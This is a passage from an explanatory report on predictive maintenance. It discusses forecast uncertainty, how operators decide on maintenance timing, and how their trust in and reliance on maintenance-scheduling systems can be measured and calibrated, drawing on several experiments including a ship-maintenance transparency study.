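A forecast of remaining useful life gives the operator more information than an alert does, but according to *Evaluating RUL Predictive Models* (2026), the vast majority of studies predict a single number. The heavily used ship's engine had an estimated 25 hours left, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, so its chance of failing before port was 24%. With a standard deviation of 5 hours the chance would be 8%, and with 20 hours it would be 36%. If the threshold is 10%, the ship should carry on when the standard deviation is 5 hours and stop for a service when it is 10 or 20, even though the estimate is 25 hours in all three cases.

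An uncertainty range therefore gives the failure probability p used in the threshold rule. It also shows how long before the expected failure to do maintenance, since waiting until the expected failure time makes sense only when a failure costs little more than planned work.

Kamariotis and colleagues used 2,000 simulated parts to measure how uncertainty affects cost. When they cut the typical forecast error from roughly 40% of the remaining life to 15%, the cost of every rule they tried moved much closer to the cost with perfect foresight. With less uncertainty, parts under a simple threshold rule failed less often, and the more cautious rules no longer replaced parts so early.

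The forecast's range also has to be calibrated, meaning that over many cases the true remaining life falls inside the 90% range 90% of the time. If the model puts its typical error at 5 hours when it is really 10, the chief engineer will sail on believing that the risk is 8% when it is 24%. Koutas and Straub used calibrated forecasts in their main simulation. Their results varied much more on the C-MAPSS jet-engine data, where the forecasts came from a neural network. They attributed this partly to poor calibration and partly to the small test set.

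Forecasts also tend to be least accurate when there is most time to act on them. *Evaluating RUL Predictive Models* tested five models on 50 days of vibration data from a wind turbine bearing. The best accuracy (100% minus the average percentage error) was 73% at 30 days before failure and 91% at 3 days. The 91% overstates how well the model did, because it missed the direction in which the bearing's condition was changing. Three days' notice is also of little use if a new bearing takes six weeks to arrive.

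Planners can decide when to order a part separately from when to fit it. Kamariotis and colleagues base their ordering rule on the chance of failure during the delivery time plus one more decision interval. A spare that comes too early costs money to store, and one that comes too late leaves the machine idle. If storage is cheap, the planner can order the part on a vague early forecast and wait for a better one before deciding when to fit it.

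### How do people decide without advice?

Tan and Basten turned their model into a game to see whether people follow the threshold. They assigned each of 180 students at a Chinese university to one of five treatments. Every student played 20 rounds, each with a new imaginary machine that earned 1 yuan per period. The screen showed the exact chance of failure for the current period, and the student chose whether to pay 1 yuan for prevention, which ended the round, or to continue. The students kept what they earned, an average of about 51 yuan including a fee for attending.

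Three treatments differed in the cost of a failure. In the other two, that cost stayed at 4 yuan but the risk rose faster. Tan and Basten estimated each player's threshold as the midpoint between the risk at which the player acted and the risk one period earlier. The last two columns compare average earnings per round with what the best rule would have earned on the same machines.

| Cost of failure | Largest rise in risk per period | Best threshold | Measured threshold | Earned (yuan) | Best rule (yuan) |
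|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 5 points | 0.17 | 0.16 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.17 | 3.62 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 15 points | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

In the first three treatments, players acted too late when a failure was expensive and too early when it was cheap. The best threshold is 15 percentage points higher for a loss of 4 than for a loss of 10, but the players' measured threshold was only about 2 points higher. Acting late cost them more, as players facing the large loss earned 35% less than the best rule would have, against 9% less for those facing the small loss.

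The measured thresholds exclude rounds in which the machine failed before the player acted, but the failure rates also suggest that players waited too long when the loss was large and acted too early when it was small. With the large loss, 40% of rounds ended in failure, compared with 18% under the best rule. With the small loss, 54% did, compared with 72% under the best rule, which lets most machines fail because each extra period of earnings is worth the risk. A maintenance manager who looked only at breakdowns in the small-loss rounds would have mistaken acting too early for good performance.

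The measured threshold rose from 0.17 to 0.27 as the risk climbed faster, although the speed of wear should have made no difference. Tan and Basten attribute this to people responding to both the number of periods that have passed and the risk on the screen. Someone who tends to act around the sixth period will act at a higher risk if the machine wears faster.

Two further experiments support this. In one, 150 students played a game in which the risk of failure rose by the same known amount each period. When the cost of failure fell from 10 to 4, the best period to act moved from the 4th to the 10th, but the most common choice moved only from the 6th to the 7th. In the other, the risk stayed at 10% throughout, so the 49 players should never have paid for prevention. They still paid in 24% of rounds when a failure cost 4 and in 33% when it cost 6, most often after several periods had passed.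 Perhaps they felt that the machine was due to fail.

Tan and Basten also fitted several psychological models to the players' choices. Anticipated regret, the wish to avoid later feeling that one chose wrongly, was the best single explanation, and adding loss aversion and distorted views of probability improved the fit. Players became more willing to act as they played more rounds, which brought them closer to the best rule when losses were large but further from it when losses were small.

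Tan and Basten repeated the original game at a workshop with 39 practitioners and researchers who work on condition-based maintenance. Much as in the original game, the risk at which participants acted didn't differ significantly with the cost of a failure, but it did differ with the speed of wear. With seven or eight people in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of cost. Participants also played on their phones for no money, and the results combine practitioners and researchers. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that expertise removes the bias.

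Tan and Basten suggest that managers could correct the timing by changing how often operators have to decide, since frequent decisions may prompt early action and infrequent ones may delay it. They didn't test this on otherwise identical machines. Giving operators a proposed maintenance date instead of a probability might also help. The players already had a perfect forecast, and their main mistake was giving too little weight to the cost of a failure. Software can include that cost when it calculates the date, if someone has entered the right figure.

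## How can an operator's trust be matched to the system's reliability?

Operators usually can't repeat the calculation behind a proposed maintenance date, so whether they follow the proposal depends partly on how much they trust the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Little of the research on calibrated trust comes from maintenance, and most experiments have used simulated flights, drones, pictures or medical questions.

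### What does it mean to trust a machine?

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied organisations, had gone further in 1995, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

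The two definitions differ for a chief engineer who thinks highly of the AI scheduler but rejects its proposal to postpone an engine service before an ocean crossing. Under Lee and See's definition, the engineer trusts the scheduler but has other reasons for caution, while under the older one the engineer doesn't trust it, at least for this voyage. Lee and See separate the attitude from the behaviour because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect behaviour. For example, an engineer with no time to check a proposal may accept it without trusting it.

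A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what operators do. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite experiments in which people's stated trust differed considerably from their behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, measured how willing participants said they were to rely on the system in later decisions. This is closer to behaviour than a measure of attitude, but it still only records what people say they intend to do.

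Mayer and colleagues held that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. A machine has no principles or goodwill, so Lee and See substitute performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system has achieved so far, process is whether its method suits the task, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. A chief engineer might rate a scheduler highly on performance because its last five forecasts were right, but poorly on purpose because head office bought it to cut spending on parts.

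*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Hoff and Bashir in which trust in automation comes from the person's disposition, their experience with the system, and the situation.

Disposition, a general tendency to trust machines, matters most at the start, when the operator has little else to go on. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs investigation.

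Experience includes what operators see for themselves and what they hear from colleagues. False alarms make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one experiment that Lee and See describe, a rumour that understated the false alarm rate cancelled out this effect. Lee and See also report that a system's worst behaviour strongly influences trust, and that people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves. If a firm switches on its scheduler before fixing the obvious faults, operators may still trust it less long after the faults are fixed.

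The situation includes the risk, the workload, the difficulty of the task and the operator's confidence in doing it alone. In another study that Lee and See cite, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a system's errors would probably reduce trust more for a chief engineer who has run the same engine for ten years than for one who is new to it.

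### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the main mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation where it isn't fit for the job. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. In a single decision, the equivalent mistakes are overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

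Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for when designers or managers automate a job without enough thought for how this will affect the people who work with the automation. For example, a factory might install failure alerts and cancel the technicians' inspection rounds without asking which faults only the rounds would find.

Automation bias occurs when people let a system's advice replace their own checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviours, links it to inappropriate use of AI advice. Having other work to do seems to make it worse. According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. The pattern held when researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with rarer faults. Lee and See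 add that it may be sensible to check a reliable system only occasionally. A chief engineer who reads proposals between other jobs is in much the same position as the busy pilots. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* also cites several studies that link harder tasks to more overreliance.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm make a forecasting mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake. In another experiment, participants looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs preferred their own judgement to that of a more accurate decision aid. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that other studies have found "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice from a model than to advice from a person. A firm therefore can't assume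 that its crews will trust a system too much, or that they will trust it too little. Operators may also reject advice for organisational reasons, such as who gets blamed for a breakdown.

### Alerts, silence and risk

Operators have to judge what it means when the system raises an alert and also what it means when it doesn't. Compliance is acting as an alert or a proposal suggests. Reliance is taking no action because the system has raised no alert. (Many researchers use "reliance" for following any advice, and "overreliance" and "underreliance" have that broader sense.)

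Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether compliance and reliance respond to different errors. Their 88 participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system. Each participant used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed events for others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

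If maintenance works the same way, technicians who get many false alerts may stop responding to alerts but still leave a machine alone when it has none. Technicians whose detector has missed several failures may respond promptly to every alert but go back to inspecting machines that have no alerts.

The experiment also tested whether system errors change operators' behaviour by changing their trust. Trust explained at least part of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence suggested that it did not explain the effect of misses on reliance. The different components of trust had a detectable influence only among participants in a high-risk group. In a dissertation reporting the same work, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), Chancey argues that trust comes into play only if operators have a clear choice about depending on the system and recognise that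 the choice carries a risk.

A chief engineer's opinion of the scheduler may matter little while the ship is in port with a spare engine, but a great deal before a week at sea. Trials with volunteers who have nothing at stake may therefore understate the role of trust. The results also suggest that if technicians have stopped relying on a detector because it misses failures, reassuring them is unlikely to help much, and reducing the misses should help more.

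A proposal to postpone a service doesn't fit neatly into either category. An operator who accepts it is complying, but nobody services the machine, just as if the system had raised no alert. It is unclear whether false alarms or misses would do more to discourage operators from accepting such proposals.

### Why isn't it enough to match the acceptance rate?

Accepting 90% of the proposals from a system that is right 90% of the time does not necessarily mean that an operator's trust is calibrated. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposals are right, and that rejecting a wrong proposal is always the correct decision. Three operators could then respond as follows.

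| Operator | Accepts | Right proposals accepted (of 90) | Wrong proposals rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90 at random | 90 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong ones | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

An operator who accepts recommendations at random, at a rate equal to the system's reliability, still does worse than one who accepts every recommendation without thinking. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, anywhere from 33% to 100% of their decisions can be correct.

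The acceptance rate has to be split into the share of correct proposals that the operator accepts and the share of incorrect ones that the operator rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Operators can rarely identify each wrong proposal, but they may recognise the situations in which wrong proposals are common. Suppose 80 of the 100 proposals concern engines on the usual fuel, and 78 of them are right. The other 20 concern engines on a new fuel, and only 12 are right. An operator who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions, and one who rejects all 20 new-fuel proposals makes 86. An operator who accepts the 80 and has the engine inspected before deciding on each of the 20 makes 98, if the inspections give the right answer. Lee and See use the term specificity for how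 far trust varies with the part of the system, the moment and the conditions.

These counts treat all mistakes as equally bad, but with proposals, as with alerts, some mistakes do more harm than others. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that how people follow advice and how good their decisions are need separate measures. For example, imagine that all 100 proposals are to postpone a service, and that 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If accepting a wong one causes a loss of 10 units and rejecting a right one causes a loss of 1, accepting everything loses 100 units and rejecting everything loses 90.

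### What if the operator would have agreed anyway?

When a chief engineer was already going to service the engine at hour 70, accepting a proposal to do so reveals nothing about trust. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a method by Schemmer and colleagues that counts only disagreements. Participants decide, see the advice and decide again. The method then gives two scores:

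Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct decision / times the person was right and the advice was wrong

Ideally, both scores would be 1. For example, a chief engineer might record in 100 cases whether to keep or change the planned date, and then look at the scheduler's proposal. They agree in 80 cases and are both right in 76 of them. In the 20 disagreements, the scheduler is right 14 times and the engineer 6 times. The engineer switches in 10 of the 14 cases where the scheduler is right, a relative AI reliance of 0.71, and keeps the original decision in 3 of the 6 where the scheduler is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.50. The engineer's final decision is correct in 89 cases, compared with 82 for the engineer alone and 90 for the scheduler alone.

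*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Someone who judged every disagreement perfectly would follow the scheduler 14 times in 20 and make 96 correct decisions. The chief engineer followed it 13 times, which allows at most 95 correct decisions. The engineer therefore lost one correct decision by following it slightly too rarely, which the paper calls reliance loss, and lost six more by following it on the wrong occasions, which it calls discrimination loss. The paper's own benchmark is the best that a perfectly rational person could do with the available information, which might be fewer than 96 correct decisions.

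The two losses may need different remedies. If operators misjudge the system's accuracy, the firm can give them the correct figure. If they know its accuracy but can't tell good proposals from bad ones, they need better information or a reason to examine each case more carefully.

Few plants ask operators for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses a control group who decided without AI to estimate how often people would have disagreed with the advice. A fleet could do something similar by comparing ships that receive advice with ships that don't, if their engines and routes are alike.

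Maintenance dates also allow partial agreement. Love and colleagues use a measure called the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the engineer first chose hour 100, the scheduler proposed hour 70 and the engineer settled on hour 85, the weight given to the scheduler's advice is (85 − 100) / (70 − 100) = 0.5. Earlier studies, mostly with human advisers, typically found an average weight of about 0.3, so people gave their own view more weight than the advice. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a pattern, see a machine's estimate and answer again. A simple averaging model described their behaviour best.

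Averaging is often a good way to combine two estimates of a quantity, but it can be a bad way to choose a maintenance date. For the heavily used engine in the earlier example, the forecast put the most likely time of failure at hour 85, the same hour as the compromise. It would be safer to combine the engineer's and the system's estimates of remaining life first, and then work out the date from the costs.

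### Why is trust hard to calibrate in maintenance?

All these measures require knowing which proposals were right. In Love and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer appeared after every trial, but in maintenance it is often never known.

When the system proposes changing a service date, only waiting until the later date clearly shows whether the part would have lasted, and waiting is also the riskier choice. If the system proposes advancing a service from hour 100 to hour 70 and the operator accepts, nobody sees whether the old part would have failed before hour 100. If the operator rejects the proposal, the engine either fails or reaches hour 100. If the system instead proposes postponing the service from hour 100 to hour 130, accepting shows whether the part lasts, while rejecting means that a technician removes the part at hour 100 without knowing whether it would have lasted until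 hour 130.

Misplaced trust can sustain itself, whether a crew trusts the system too much or too little. A crew that accepts every proposal to service early never discovers which ones were unnecessary, and one that rejects every postponement never discovers that the parts would have lasted. Lee and See describe a similar loop in automation generally, in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow.

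The feedback that does arrive is sparse. A ship that receives one proposal a month and learns the right answer in a quarter of cases would need more than six years to collect 20 results. Even then, a system that was right only 80% of the time would have about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 of the 20 right, the score expected of a system that was right 90% of the time. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the model, and half the crew might have left. Pooling results across a fleet would help, although engines that run under different conditions may not be comparable.

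Missing feedback also distorts the data that engineers use to train the model. Suppose 100 machines show a vibration pattern that leads to failure within a week in half of cases if nobody acts. Technicians service 80 of the machines immediately, and 10 of the other 20 fail. The log then contains 10 failures for 100 occurrences of the pattern. If engineers retrain the model on this log without accounting for the servicing, it will estimate the risk at 10% instead of 50%. It may stop raising alerts for the pattern, and the next 100 machines could have 50 failures.

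Statisticians call the records of the 80 machines censored, because they show only that each part lasted until its service. Standard methods can handle this if the technicians' choice of machines did not depend on their condition. But good technicians service the worst-sounding machines first. The 20 they left alone were probably in better condition than average, so even a careful analysis may understate the risk.

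Engineers sometimes compensate for the rarity of failures by giving them extra weight in the training data, which can make a model predict failure too often. An experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggests that such imbalance also makes the model's advice harder to judge. With help from AI, 46 online participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI model had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version disrupted participants' ability to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, whereas the balanced version could improve that ability over time. The participants were laypeople, and technicians might notice sooner that a system keeps predicting the same fault.

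### Recovering the missing feedback

Manufacturers have had little chance to learn which remedies work. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes trust calibration as a design requirement for systems that assign work to people, but finds that mathematical scheduling models leave it out. It also cites reviews which found that research on Industry 5.0 in manufacturing neglects workers' trust, and that practical tests lag behind proposed frameworks.

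The simplest way to check the system's forecasts is to inspect the parts that technicians remove. The scheduler's proposal to replace a bearing early was probably right if the old bearing has a crack, and probably premature if it looks new. Technicians already inspect removed parts, so the extra work is mainly recording the finding next to the forecast and showing the operator both. They should also inspect some parts removed on the ordinary schedule, because otherwise the firm will learn how many of the system's warnings were false but not how many worn parts it missed.

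An inspection can't settle every case. Wear shows that a part was deteriorating, but not whether it would have failed at hour 85 or hour 140, and an intermittent electrical fault may leave no trace. For cheap, standard parts such as bearings, a firm could run some of the removed ones to failure on a test rig, though the rig would have to simulate the real machine's loads.

A firm can also run a new system silently, recording its forecasts while the crew keeps to its existing plan. Because nobody acts on the forecasts, they don't change the outcomes, so engineers can identify false alerts and missed failures and collect undistorted training data. The crew also doesn't use the system during its least reliable months, which matters if early failures do lasting damage to trust. But the crew will gain no experience of the system unless someone shows them the results afterwards.

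Silent running tests proposals to advance a service much better than proposals to postpone one. If the existing plan replaces every part at hour 100, the trial can show whether a part forecast to fail at hour 85 does fail then, but not whether a part forecast to last 160 hours would have reached hour 130. The firm also needs a rule for when to reveal the system's output, because it would be hard to justify withholding a strong warning about a machine that could injure someone.

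Training can make up for the slow pace of real feedback. An instructor can show operators the forecasts from 40 past cases, ask for a decision on each and then reveal what happened. In one afternoon, operators would see more results than in years on board. The cases should include the system's known faults. Lee and See report that a small but unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault in advance. An operator who has learned that the forecasts run 10 hours too long after an oil change can correct for it. Operators who expect perfection can end up abandoning a system after its first mistake.

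Practice without the system may also help. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated display of engine status while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. The task unfolded over seconds and minutes, so the result is weak evidence for decisions about next week's service.

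### Correcting trust during the decision

Another approach is to detect misplaced trust and prompt the operator to reconsider. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability, and participants knew that manual inspection was right about 75% of the time on average.

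Okamura and Yamada defined overtrust as choosing the drone's automatic inspection when the participant would have done better themselves. The software showed a prompt when someone chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw no prompts, and each of the others saw a different kind. Of the 194 people who took part, 116 got far enough to be included in the analysis.

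| Prompt | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, the storm and the falling indicator made no significant difference to what people chose. All four groups with prompts switched to manual inspection significantly more often during the storm. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. The group that saw it was also significantly better than the group without prompts at telling potholes from intact road. The differences in the share of correct results weren't statistically significant, so the evidence that prompts changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they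 made inspections more accurate.

The prompt helped because it got people to do more inspections manually, and their manual inspections during the storm were right about 86% of the time. But a chief engineer who rejects a forecast based on three weeks of vibration data may have no equally good alternative. Okamura and Yamada also knew exactly when the drone became unreliable, because they had set its reliability. A maintenance system would need another trigger for the prompt, such as a failed sensor or an engine running under conditions missing from the training data. If the trigger were too sensitive, operators would probably learn to ignore the prompts, as they learn to ignore false alerts.

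Machine self-assessment, in which a system estimates whether each of its answers is correct, would supply such a trigger. Many neural networks already attach a probability to each answer, but it can be high even when the answer is wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to predict whether an image classifier's label was right. When the predicted chance was low, the screen displayed a request for help. Sixteen participants, in two rounds of eight, each worked through 50 images with this classifier and another 50 with one that used the ordinary probabilities. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, so each made about 10 mistakes in 50 images.

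In the first round, participants let through an average of 2.4 mistakes with the self-assessing classifier and 4.8 with the other. They also took over less often when the classifier was right, 4.1 times instead of 9.4. The team's accuracy was 95% with the self-assessing classifier and 90% with the other. Reported trust in the self-assessing classifier was about 34% higher in the first round and 52% higher in the second, although the two classifiers were equally accurate. Overreliance and underreliance both fell, which matters because higher trust alone would be a doubtful benefit.

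The participants were all engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study, and all had experience with AI. They were labelling clear pictures of things like ships and dogs, so they could easily help the classifier whenever it needed it. Maintenance poses a further obstacle because the second network learns from examples of right and wrong answers, which maintenance records lack. Warmsley and colleagues also note that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations. An engine running on a new fuel would be an unfamiliar situation.

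The last remedy, which needs no new model, is to have the operator enter a date, or at least choose between keeping and changing the plan, before the software displays its proposal. This makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and it gives the firm the data to calculate the scores for disagreements. It also keeps the two judgements independent, and *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgements can improve accuracy. However, the low average weight of advice in earlier studies suggests that people who have committed themselves to an answer may not move far enough towards a better one.

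Deciding first also takes time. A planner with alerts from 200 pumps can't form a separate opinion on every one, and someone who must enter a date to get past the screen will probably enter the planned one. Requiring a first decision only for expensive machines and a random sample of the rest seems more practical. Operators who have no basis for an opinion should be able to answer "don't know", because that shows the firm where the human check on the system is weakest.

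## Does telling the operator more lead to better decisions?

An operator with no basis for judging a proposal might gain one if the system showed more about its reasoning, its reliability and the expected consequences. Researchers call this transparency. But the extra information takes time to read, and it may make operators bolder or more cautious without making them better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

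### What could the system show?

Many experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving the facts of a situation, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) matches each of these with a level of information that the system should provide.

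For the heavily used ship's engine, the first level would be the system's proposal to service it at hour 70 instead of hour 100. The second would be the reason for the proposal, which is that vibration and oil temperature have both been rising for three weeks. The third would be the system's forecast, including a 93% chance of failure before hour 100 and the forecast's typical error. The levels are independent, so a display can show the third without the second.

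In the 2018 version of the model, the operator also gives information to the system. If the screen shows that the forecast assumes full load all the way to port, the chief engineer can correct that assumption.

A model that Lyons published in 2013 sorts the information by subject instead. The examples here are invented.

| Subject | What a maintenance scheduler might show |
|---|---|
| Intention | The goal is the lowest total cost of parts and breakdowns |
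| Task | A new estimate of remaining life is under way |
| Analysis | The forecast depends mostly on vibration and uses no oil data |
| Environment | The next port is 18 running hours away |
| Operator | The chief engineer has been on duty for 14 hours |
| Teamwork | The scheduler proposes the date and the chief engineer approves it |

Chen and colleagues put both the chance that the system is right and the consequences of its proposal in the third level of their model. Lyons's model groups the chance of being right with the analysis and the consequences with the environment. An experiment on ship maintenance suggests that this distinction matters, because the two kinds of information had quite different effects on what people accepted.

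### The Seanatic experiment

Seanatic is a French project to develop predictive maintenance for ships. It aims to make ships cheaper to operate and to improve the design of future ones, according to *SEANATIC*, a page from ENSM, the maritime school that hosts the project's user tests. Simon, Rauffet and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*, used the project's interface to study compliance with maintenance proposals.

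The participants were 39 engineering students with an average age of 22, who each received a short introduction to maintenance at sea and a 10-euro gift card. Each student decided on eight proposals to change a date in the maintenance management system. Every proposal moved the date by 30% of the service interval, so a job due every 100 hours would move to hour 70 or hour 130. Some proposals concerned critical work, such as changing an oil filter, and others concerned less critical work, such as cleaning the turbocharger.

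Participants could always see the data behind a proposal. The display then added one of three things. It gave the system's reliability, which was 90% every time, or a short text on the risks to the maintenance work, the equipment and the team's schedule, or both. These are the shares of proposals that participants accepted:

| Proposal | Reliability shown | Risks shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
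| Advance critical work | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| Advance less critical work | 100% | 26% | 71% |
| Postpone critical work | 95% | 31% | 48% |
| Postpone less critical work | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Average of the four | 88% | 54% | 73% |

Simon and colleagues report the two lowest figures, 26% and 31%, each "against 80%". According to the chart captions, everyone in these comparisons saw the risks, so the differences reflect how critical the work was, not whether people saw the risks. The figure for advancing work was 26% when the work was less critical and 80% when it was critical. The figure for postponing work was 31% when the work was critical and 80% when it was less critical.

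In the table, when the system proposed advancing less critical work, compliance was 100% with the reliability figure and 26% with the risks. When it proposed postponing critical work, compliance was 95% with the reliability figure and 31% with the risks. Nobody decided without added information, so the risk text may have lowered compliance, the reliability figure may have raised it, or both.

Participants who saw the risks mostly agreed to do critical work early and to postpone less critical work, and mostly refused to postpone critical work or do less critical work early. Simon and colleagues suggest that people accept a change to critical work if it reduces the danger, and accept a delay if little depends on the job. When participants saw only the reliability figure, they agreed more often to postpone critical work than less critical work, which is hard to explain as a response to danger.

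The results are preliminary, and the 2022 paper includes no significance tests. Simon and colleagues also report that each participant made eight decisions, but they describe twelve combinations of display, criticality and direction and don't explain which participants saw which combinations. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a gap between 100% and 26% is unlikely to be.

### Trust and perceived risk

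After each decision, participants also rated their trust in the system and the risk they perceived. In the researchers' 2023 analysis of these ratings, participants who accepted a proposal reported more trust and less risk than those who refused. Neither a general liking for technology nor a general tendency to trust it made a significant difference to acceptance.

The display affected ratings of both trust and risk. The researchers report the differences as odds, the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. When the screen showed only the risks, the odds of a higher trust rating were about a quarter of what they were when it showed only the reliability figure, and the odds of a higher risk rating were about six times as high. Showing both gave results in between. Participants gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

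Oddly, participants perceived more risk when the work was moderately critical than when it was highly critical, with odds about three times as high. This may be because crews clean a turbocharger less often than they change an oil filter, so a 30% change to its interval is a longer one. Participants may also have counted disruption to the schedule as a risk and seen little reason to accept it for a less critical job. Or perhaps, after a short introduction, they didn't share the researchers' view of which jobs mattered most. A chief engineer might have perceived more risk in the highly critical work.

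In *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust and risk*, Simon, Rauffet and Guérin (2024) report that, in the same kind of task, trust predicted decisions and the strength of that relationship depended on perceived risk. Compliance was notably lower when the display showed the expected consequences of changing highly critical work.

In the 2022 figures, acceptance also depended on whether a proposal advanced or postponed the work. With the risks on the screen, participants accepted 80% of proposals to advance critical work but only 31% of proposals to postpone it. The average acceptance rates for critical work (56%) and less critical work (53%) don't show this gap. A firm testing a new display should therefore count advances and postponements separately.

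### Were the refusals right?

Simon and colleagues conclude that showing risks builds appropriate trust better than showing reliability. But lower compliance is an improvement only if the refused proposals were wrong, and they don't report which, if any, were.

Suppose the system really was right 90% of the time for every type of proposal, and the correct decision was always to accept a right proposal and refuse a wrong one. Participants who saw the risks accepted an average of 54 proposals in 100, so they made at most 64 correct decisions, which would require refusing all 10 wrong proposals. Participants who saw the reliability figure accepted 88, so they made at least 78 correct decisions, even if they accepted all 10 wrong proposals. On these assumptions, people decided worse with the risk display than with the reliability display.

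The best defence of the risk display is that a proposal can be bad even when its forecast is accurate. Suppose "90% reliable" means that a postponed part lasts until its new date nine times in ten. Moving a service from hour 100 to hour 130 saves about 0.3 of the cost of a service, as before, but now carries a 10% chance of failure. The delay is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about four times as much as a service. A failure that could disable the engine at sea would cost far more than that. Operators would then be right to refuse every such postponement, even though nine forecasts in ten were correct, and a 31% acceptance rate would be too high.

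This defence is weaker for the refusals to bring forward less critical work. If a part has a 90% chance of failing before its planned service, servicing it 30 hours early is worthwhile once a failure costs about a third more than the service. Participants who saw the risks refused 74% of these proposals. They may have assumed that a dirty turbocharger could wait, or the warning about the team's schedule may have discouraged them.

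So the risk display may have improved decisions about critical work but worsened decisions about minor work. To find out, researchers would need to fix the costs and outcome of each proposal in advance, then count correct acceptances and correct refusals separately.

The reliability figure was the same for every proposal, so it didn't help participants find the one in ten that was wrong. In the earlier example of engines on two fuels, a display that showed 98% for the usual fuel and 60% for the new one would help the chief engineer see which proposals were worth an inspection, but one that showed 90% for all of them would not.

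### A robot with partial information

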